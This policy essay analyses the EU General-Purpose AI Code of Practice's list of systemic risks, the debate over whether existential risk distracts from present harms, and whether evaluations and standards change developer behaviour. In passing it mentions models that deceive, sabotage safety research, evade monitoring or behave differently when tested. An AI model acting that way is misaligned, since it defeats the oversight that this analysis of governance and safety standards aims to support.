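The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's drafters had to turn this definition into a list companies could use. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks, and the final text has four that every signatory must assess.

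| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | On the list | Mandatory |
| Cyberattacks | On the list | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | On the list | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | On the list, together with disinformation | Mandatory |
| AI that automates AI research | On the list | A possible source of risk, partly covered under loss of control |
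| Large-scale discrimination | On the list | An example to consider |
| Large-scale privacy violations | Optional | An example to consider |
| Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | An open question | An example to consider |

The second draft separated a main list of risks from "additional risks for consideration", which included threats to infrastructure and fundamental rights. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that even the parts the chairs had left unchanged might still change. The third draft, of March 2025, put discrimination and all the other risks to fundamental rights in the optional group. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the drafters "seesawed" over which risks counted as systemic.

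CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains that companies had to set risk tiers, including an unacceptable one, only for the risks on the main list. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the company had identified. A company that left out discrimination would therefore face no limit on it and no outside check of whether the omission was reasonable.

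### The dispute over fundamental rights

To explain the change, the drafters wrote in the third draft that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, were better suited to the optional risks. They also told companies to select one of these risks only if it was specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Quotations in the civil society letter suggest that the drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by building on frameworks that many companies already used.

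CDT answered the first reason law by law. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, such as hiring software, and not to the models inside them. The relevant duties in the EU's Digital Services Act cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some model developers do not run any such service. Data protection law can apply to models, but regulators decide that case by case. The businesses that build products on a model would have to find and fix its biases, often without information about its training data.

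CDT also argued that discrimination can depend on a model's capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This research is a good reply to the drafters' reading of the law, at least for that kind of bias, because the harm grows as models improve. It doesn't show that most risks to fundamental rights also grow with capability.

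The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in the drafting, also objected that the text was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Representatives of the institutions that had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to reject the drafters' narrow reading of systemic risk. In its *EU AI Act* comments, Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, objected instead that the mandatory risks would shut out smaller developers, and it preferred to concentrate on more immediate concerns.

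After the third draft, the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society, according to the European Commission (2025). The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, is a compromise. Signatories "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination, privacy, sexual abuse material, the environment and concentration of power when they list possible risks. They then decide which of these are systemic, and one condition is still that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. So a company must manage the four mandatory risks, but it can consider discrimination and conclude that the Code does not require it to manage that risk.

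The drafters' appeal to other laws deserves more weight than CDT gave it. Discrimination and privacy law may not fully cover AI models, but both have regulators, courts and decades of cases. It is hard to name another EU law that deals with a developer losing control of its own model. If a short list has to leave something out, there is a reasonable case for keeping loss of control on it. The case is weaker for cyberattacks, which other laws also cover.

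The Code's drafting involved plenty of deliberate effort to address existential risk, and Yoshua Bengio, who has written about extreme AI risks, chaired one of the working groups. The Code therefore does not refute the claim that standards neglect existential risk without such effort. However, it does show that rules for frontier AI no longer normally neglect this risk. General standards, such as NIST's, are still a better example of that neglect.

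None of the Code's four definitions mentions extinction or sets a higher requirement for harms humanity could not recover from. The Code lists irreversibility among the features that can make a risk systemic, but a company could satisfy the biological item by studying attacks that kill thousands, without asking whether its model could help cause something far worse. People who care specifically about existential risk could achieve more by asking for scenarios at that scale than by asking for another item on the list.

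### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Even a real and neglected danger may not be worth covering in a standard if it displaces something more important. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts that a *Nature* editorial that year told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Critics of this kind fear that stories about extinction will take attention away from present harms, and they can point to solid evidence of those harms. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which the civil society letter quotes, described scams, biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual abuse imagery as already well established.

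Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to members of the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not explain the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how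 significant they would be.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted P-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat an effect as more than chance only when this value is below 0.05.

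| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18, P below 0.01 | Up 0.12, P = 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, P = 0.37 | Up 0.07, P = 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, P = 0.051 | Up 0.11, P = 0.67 |

Only one of the six results suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, though that experiment had no British participants and so was not an exact repeat. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely.

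This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* still treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

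### Displacement inside institutions

Standards committees have limited meetings and pages, so they may have to make choices that newspaper readers don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Zurich experiments leave open how institutions divide their funding, expertise and attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

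Critics who blame talk of extinction for distracting from real harms need to show cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks their argument into steps and questions each one. For instance, some critics say that such talk causes the distraction by increasing hype and investment. The paper suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction.

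The EU Code provides some evidence that existential risk displaces other concerns, since the drafters kept loss of control on the mandatory list and took discrimination off it. But the civil society groups mainly blamed the "huge pressure" they feared the chairs were under to keep the Code minimal so that more companies would sign. If they were right, removing loss of control would probably have shortened the list without restoring discrimination. CDT wanted both on the list, which suggests that it did not see them as competing.

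*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that the two concerns overlap. It describes ways present harms could make other existential risks worse. For example, a society divided by AI-generated falsehoods might respond badly to a pandemic. Some clauses in standards also address both concerns directly. A requirement to let outsiders search a model for unexpected behaviour can reveal prejudice or deception, and incident reports are useful for any kind of incident.

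The overlap has limits, because a specialist in deceptive models is unlikely to be the right person to test for dialect prejudice, and money spent on that specialist's time can't be spent on other work. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds an objection about fairness. It questions whether wealthy groups in the global North should call existential risk the most important risk while people elsewhere are already suffering, though it does not dismiss existential risk. A committee drawn from AI companies and evaluators in London and San Francisco could easily underestimate harms that its members never experience.

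### Two clauses and one vacancy

Sometimes a committee has to choose which risk to address. Suppose it has room for only one more clause. Clause A addresses a familiar harm and will certainly save 1,000 lives a year. Clause B addresses extinction and may not work, but if it does, it will cut the yearly risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, for instance from 0.05% to 0.04%. These figures are invented.

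With 8 billion people alive, a successful clause B would prevent this many expected deaths a year:

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

"Expected" means an average over everything that might happen. In almost every year, clause B would make no visible difference, because the extinction would not have happened anyway. If p is the chance that clause B works, it beats clause A when:

p × 800,000 > 1,000

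So p must be above 0.125%, or one chance in 800. This calculation includes only people alive today, and clause B comes out ahead even on that basis. The threshold would be lower if the calculation also included the future generations that extinction would prevent.

This is the strongest reason for giving existential risk priority. On these figures, someone who thought clause B had only a 1% chance of working should still prefer it, because that is eight times the chance it needs. Calling the danger speculative is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

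However, the result depends heavily on the size of the reduction. If a successful clause B cut the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, a hundredth as much, it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths and would need a 12.5% chance of working to match clause A. At a tenth of that reduction, it would prevent 800, and clause A would be the better choice even if clause B were certain to work. A committee cannot determine by experiment which of these reductions is correct.

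Clause B could also backfire. A strict rule might drive development to less careful companies, or take experts away from a more useful safeguard. Suppose it has a 1% chance of reducing the risk and a 0.9% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The net chance is 0.1%, which is worth 800 expected lives, so clause A would save more lives in expectation. A member who was confident that clause B had a 1% chance of helping would need to be almost as confident about its chance of doing harm, and few people could claim that much precision. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about drastic measures applies most strongly here.

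### Can a committee use such estimates?

A committee that simply followed the arithmetic would be easy to exploit. Even with little evidence, any group could get its concerns into a standard by describing a large enough disaster and claiming a one-in-800 chance of preventing it. Committee members can also reasonably give extra weight to lives they are sure of saving, especially if the people at risk have been waiting years for protection.

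But a committee that refuses to estimate p and chooses clause A because clause B is "too speculative" has still decided, in effect, either that p is below 0.125% or that expected deaths are the wrong thing to count, and it should be able to say which. *Big bang, low bar* makes a related complaint that people who dismiss extreme risks from AI ignore how risk management works in general. Engineers, for example, inspect dams even when failure is unlikely.

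Ranges are more useful than single figures. Suppose members agree only that clause B has between a 1% and a 20% chance of working and that success would cut the yearly risk by between 0.001 and 0.01 percentage points. The lowest combination would save 800 expected lives and the highest 160,000. Clause B falls below 1,000 only near the bottom of this range, so the members could prefer it without agreeing on exact figures, provided they had also considered whether it might backfire. If the ranges fell evenly on both sides of 1,000, the arithmetic would not help and they would have to decide on other grounds.

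Campos explains that the EU Code already requires companies to estimate risk and lets them use ranges, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone will misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. He expects governments to see these estimates before the public does, because companies worry about how the estimates would look. An estimate for extinction would be much less reliable than one for a thousand deaths, because extinction has no smaller-scale precedents to learn from.

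Drafters can also give weight to severe risks without using numbers. The first draft of the Code proposed stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm", and the final text recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Under this wording, a company cannot ignore a danger just because nobody can measure it. However, a committee cannot use the wording to choose between clauses A and B, because it does not specify how much to give up to guard against such a danger.

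A committee in that position should first look for undemanding versions of clause B, such as a duty to report every case in which a model tries to disable or evade its monitoring. This rule would take up little space in a standard and would be unlikely to backfire badly. It would also produce evidence about how often models behave this way, which the committee could use when considering more demanding clauses.

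## Whether evaluators and standards are the right means

The fourth premise of the argument for steering is that standards change what developers do about existential risk. If they don't, giving that risk priority in a standard achieves nothing. The fifth premise is that evaluators are fit to write the part of a standard that covers this risk. Their fitness depends on legitimacy as well as knowledge, because people who never chose the evaluators would have to live with their priorities.

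### Do developers keep their commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far companies had kept the promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

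These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, since a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it gets a zero. High scores also don't show that the commitments worked. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they might have tested their models without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether it changed their behaviour.

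Frontier safety frameworks are more detailed, but many of their promises are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and found commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which has helped one developer write its framework, so it may have firm views on what a good framework contains.

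Promises can also weaken after publication. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' frameworks. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, or 30% if vague mentions count. They left 70% of the changes that weakened commitments unclear, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

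The exact percentages may be unreliable because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and Anthropic's policies are among those studied. A company that drops a promise it could never have kept may also behave no worse than before. But California already requires developers to justify a material change within 30 days, and Zhu proposes that they also list every change. This would take little work, and the proposal doesn't depend on the exact figures.

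### What developers did about loss of control

For existential risk, the most relevant promises concern models that act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes safeguards against models that deceive people or sabotage safety research. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The company had no definitive test of that ability, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts to conclude that the model lacked it.

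The same release also shows a framework having some effect. OpenAI activated its safeguards against cyber misuse because it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold. Similarly, it later restricted Astra before it had proof.

In September, the Midas Project made a further accusation, that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law. In May, OpenAI had published a separate framework to comply with the law, which promised to assign each new model a risk tier for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that none of its major releases since then, including Astra, came with these tiers. OpenAI did assess Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company says it is confident that it complies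 with the law.

The four categories in the new framework match the EU Code's four mandatory risks, including manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework a year earlier. So a shared standard probably changed OpenAI's written framework, but there is less evidence that it changed the company's behaviour. A fine of up to $1 million per violation gives such a large company little reason to care, and California's attorney general would not say in February whether there was an investigation.

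The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is harsher. The institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, had seven experts grade nine companies. The companies did worst on existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The panel graded against its own view of what would be adequate, so the grades don't show whether the companies would have done even less without standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of company frameworks uncertain, partly because few outsiders have checked compliance.

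David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that people need to look beyond rules and laws to the companies' culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees that determined companies can game any reasonable set of rules. That is a good argument against relying on standards alone, but outsiders can't easily change a company's culture, and worried employees can at least cite a written rule.

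### What crash tests changed

Car safety offers clearer evidence that a test can change a product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American non-profit funded by insurers, crashes cars and publishes ratings that manufacturers have no legal duty to earn. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. The first 11 cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models, and only 3 earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened their designs, and later models did much better.

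In 2016 the institute crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating for the passenger side. The passenger side shows roughly what manufacturers would have done without the test. Studies of AI commitments lack such a comparison. The test had clearly made cars safer, but some manufacturers had improved only the tested side. The institute then began to rate the passenger side too.

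Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by programming diesel cars to recognise a test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit, found the discrepancy between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Evaluation awareness could have a similar effect in AI, even if no engineer programs it.

Car testers can compare their ratings with deaths on the road. In 2011 the institute reported that drivers of cars with its best side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars with its worst. AI evaluators cannot validate a test for human extinction this way. They can check only whether their tests predict smaller failures, such as an agent evading its monitoring, and hope that the same tests are informative about larger ones.

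Experience with cars supports a limited version of the fourth premise. Standards can change behaviour, most reliably where outsiders run the tests, keep revising them and publish the results. Most AI standards don't yet meet all these conditions, and their effect on existential risk will still have to be inferred.

### Do standards fix immature methods too early?

In 2024 Apollo Research called for a "science of evals". It argued that most scientific fields begin with exploratory research and only later develop standards rigorous enough to support laws, and that AI evaluation was not yet ready for the second stage. In March 2024 Elham Tabassi of the US AI Safety Institute told TIME that the field did not know how to evaluate AI systematically. If a standard adopts a weak test, developers will invest in passing it, and a formal standards body may take years to replace it.

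Apollo compared AI evaluation with aircraft testing. A commenter on *We need a science of evals* objected that a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, capture most of what matters about an aircraft's surroundings, while people use language models in situations that differ in very many ways. If so, waiting for AI tests to become as predictive as aircraft tests could mean waiting forever.

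Evaluators have made progress since 2024, mostly in describing their tests. STREAM sets out what developers should report, the international network of safety institutes has published shared methods, and NIST has improved the statistics. Predicting how a model will behave outside these tests is still much harder. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) concludes that benchmarks and audits together still do not provide the evaluation system that widely used products need. Models have since become better at recognising tests, and METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a headline figure can vary.

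But waiting is risky too. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, because acting early may entrench ineffective policies while delay may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Apollo Research seems to have seen no contradiction between calling for a science of evals and supporting standards. In a letter to NIST written at about the same time as that call, it argued that clear standards would help small businesses compete and make investment less risky.

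These positions are compatible if early standards specify what testers must report but leave the choice of tests open. A duty to describe elicitation or report attempts to evade monitoring will probably still be useful in five years, while a safe score on a named benchmark probably won't be. The objection is therefore strong against fixed numbers but much weaker against duties to gather and share information.

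### Does passing a test become permission to proceed?

When a rule requires a developer to stop if a model fails, people easily take it to mean that the developer may continue if the model passes. The UK AI Security Institute says the science is "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, but a company under commercial pressure may still treat a pass as certification.

Gallagher describes such a case at xAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying that the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just within the limit. A score of 51% would have broken the commitment, although the difference means almost nothing for safety.

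Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as writing that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the pressure would affect any company that evaluates its own systems.

The usual reply is that developers would release their models even without a test, so catching some of the dangerous ones is an improvement. This is true only if a pass doesn't make developers much less careful. Suppose a test catches seven of 10 dangerous models. If developers keep the same safeguards, the three that get through will do less harm than the original 10. But if developers relax their safeguards after a pass, and this makes each dangerous model four times as likely to cause a disaster, the three will do as much harm as 12 would have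 done before, which is slightly worse than having no test.

Drafters can prevent most of this by making a pass necessary but not sufficient for release. The developer would have to keep monitoring and basic security in place whatever the score, and argue separately that the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU Code is close to this approach, since an evaluation is only one input to a decision that the developer must justify. The criticism is fair when a rule automatically removes safeguards after a good result.

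### Do safety tests only measure general capability?

A standard could also reward progress that would have happened anyway. In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They tested dozens of models on common capability benchmarks and combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which weights the results to best capture the differences between models. Then they calculated how closely the scores on each safety benchmark followed the capability scores.

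Scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, followed models' general capability very closely. Scores for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, had a much weaker relationship with capability. A developer that cites a benchmark like TruthfulQA as proof of its safety work may be presenting an ordinary increase in ability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

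Two ways of measuring whether a model knows how sure to be show how this happens. Suppose one model says it is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 90 right. Another says it is 60% confident and gets 60 right. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one):

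First model: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

Second model: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

The first model gets a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly, although it reports its uncertainty no more accurately. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated closely with capability, while calibration error did not.

A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something valuable. If stronger models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are safer. But developers already have strong reasons to make models more capable, so a clause requiring a higher score on such a benchmark would hardly change what they do. The paper therefore directly challenges the fourth premise.

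The challenge applies mainly to clauses that accept a rising score for honesty or good behaviour as evidence of safety. Drafters of these clauses could follow Ren and colleagues' advice and ask for each benchmark's correlation with capability. They could also compare a model only with others of similar ability. The challenge applies much less to dangerous-capability tests, which are supposed to track capability. They are meant to show when a model has become able to do harm, and a higher score leads to stricter safeguards.

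### Who sits on the committees

Even when a standard is effective, others need a reason to accept the people who wrote it. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying, tried to establish who sits on JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes European standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members, so the group searched online and found 143 people who said they were involved.

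| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or not broken down | 29 | 20% |

The count covers only people who advertise their role, and consultants may do so more than others. It may also understate the influence of large companies, which can join the national delegation of every country where they have a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak, a researcher who took part in standard-setting for a long time, adds that drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the draft from the outset. Company frameworks gave the EU Code's drafters a similar starting point.

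The European Commission replied that industry's majority was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society had more experts here than in work on other safety rules. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that transparency is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. But the code also bars participants from revealing who else attended a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory has since complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry.

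JTC 21 deals with high-risk uses of AI, so these figures don't directly show who writes rules on existential risk. They do suggest that companies will dominate a committee unless somebody organises and pays for other people to attend. This is a reason to include evaluators, but it applies equally to trade unions and consumer groups.

### The NIST and RAND dispute

American lawmakers have raised the opposite concern, that an agency might depend too much on AI safety organisations. On 14 December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about planned research grants connected with the new US AI Safety Institute. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that NIST planned a partnership with RAND. The article describes RAND as tied to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work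 out how to do the most good and includes many people concerned about existential risk.

The lawmakers criticised NIST for not being transparent and for not announcing a competition for the grants. They also questioned the quality of outside research on AI safety, and complained that the groups doing it often "hide behind secrecy". The complaint about procedure was reasonable, because an open competition would have let other organisations apply and made the choice easier to defend. The complaint about quality is harder to assess without examples, and RAND's ties to its funders don't show that its research was wrong.

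The broader charge is that a small network, funded largely by a few philanthropists, decides which dangers everyone else should worry about. There is certainly overlap between the people involved. *Trust but Verify* had 13 writers and five advisers. Two of them have since joined Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, and others have gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services. Two of the writers and one adviser also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposals on auditing.

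Such overlap is common in a young field and doesn't prove that funders dictate conclusions. But when several reports recommend the same thing, a legislator may think independent experts reached the same view separately, when some of the same people wrote the reports. The contributors' shared background could also make certain risks seem more obviously important than they are. Naming contributors' funders and later employers, as Singer and colleagues partly do, helps readers judge this.

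Defenders can reply that evaluators counterbalance companies with far more money, and that most groups with nothing to sell rely on philanthropy to take part in writing standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, set up a task force of nine experts to follow JTC 21. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, the European AI & Society Fund, which is also philanthropic, paid for it. Rejecting philanthropic funding on principle would therefore also exclude some of the main critics of the existential-risk agenda.

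Defenders also say that evaluators publish their reasons, so anyone can challenge them. This is often true of their methods but less often of their findings. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators of GPT-5 in 2025 needed OpenAI's approval to publish about tests before release, and OpenAI had the final say over the system card. The 2026 agreements give some evaluators more freedom, but companies can still redact evidence.

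Publishing reasons also doesn't give evaluators the authority to set priorities. Even if an evaluator explains clearly why it ranks loss of control above discrimination, people who face discrimination may still ask who gave it the right to choose. The fifth premise therefore holds for the technical content of a standard, which evaluators know more about than almost anyone else, but it is much weaker for the choice of priorities, which requires a public mandate that evaluators do not have.

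### Alternatives to steering by evaluators

The most obvious remedy is to broaden the committees. The European trade union confederation ETUC (2025) notes that people who don't belong to a standards organisation can still comment on a draft during the public enquiry. But commenting on a finished draft gives them much less influence than helping to write it, so the new committee members would need paid seats and a real say in decisions. Broader committees would be slower, and members without technical knowledge might still defer to the evaluators or companies on how to test a model.

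A second option is to write separate standards for separate harms. Biologists could then write the rules on pathogens, and specialists in discrimination could write theirs, without competing for space in one document. Europe already does this to some extent, with fundamental rights mostly under JTC 21 and the most extreme risks under the Code. The disadvantage is that some problems will not be covered by any committee, as CDT argued about bias in general-purpose models. People would also still disagree about priorities, because somebody has to decide which standard to fund first.

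Government agencies have a stronger claim to set priorities because elected politicians can question them. In the RAND dispute, for example, Congress could demand an explanation from NIST, whereas no voter can demand one from the AI Evaluator Forum. But the dispute also shows that an agency may turn to the same outside experts when it lacks its own, so giving the work to government mainly changes who is accountable for a standard.

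Liability doesn't require a committee to agree on detailed rules. If developers have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to find the best precautions themselves. Liability suits harms with identifiable victims, and families have already sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they link to chatbots. It is weak for the largest risks because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and after an extinction there would be no courts or plaintiffs. Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society, but a company worth $1 trillion would avoid an expected loss of at most $10 billion, so it would save money by skipping it.

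Insurance could make liability more useful for harms below that scale. Insurers pay for crash tests because safer cars reduce their claims, and AI insurers might fund evaluators for the same reason. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require explicit coverage when buying from frontier companies.

Gallagher suggests a model from accounting that combines several of these approaches. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules for company accounts. Its members must give up their previous jobs, and a compulsory levy on listed companies pays for its work. A similar board for AI could take technical proposals from evaluators without depending on developers or philanthropists for money. Congress or the supervising agency would still have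 to tell it which risks to cover and how much of each is acceptable.
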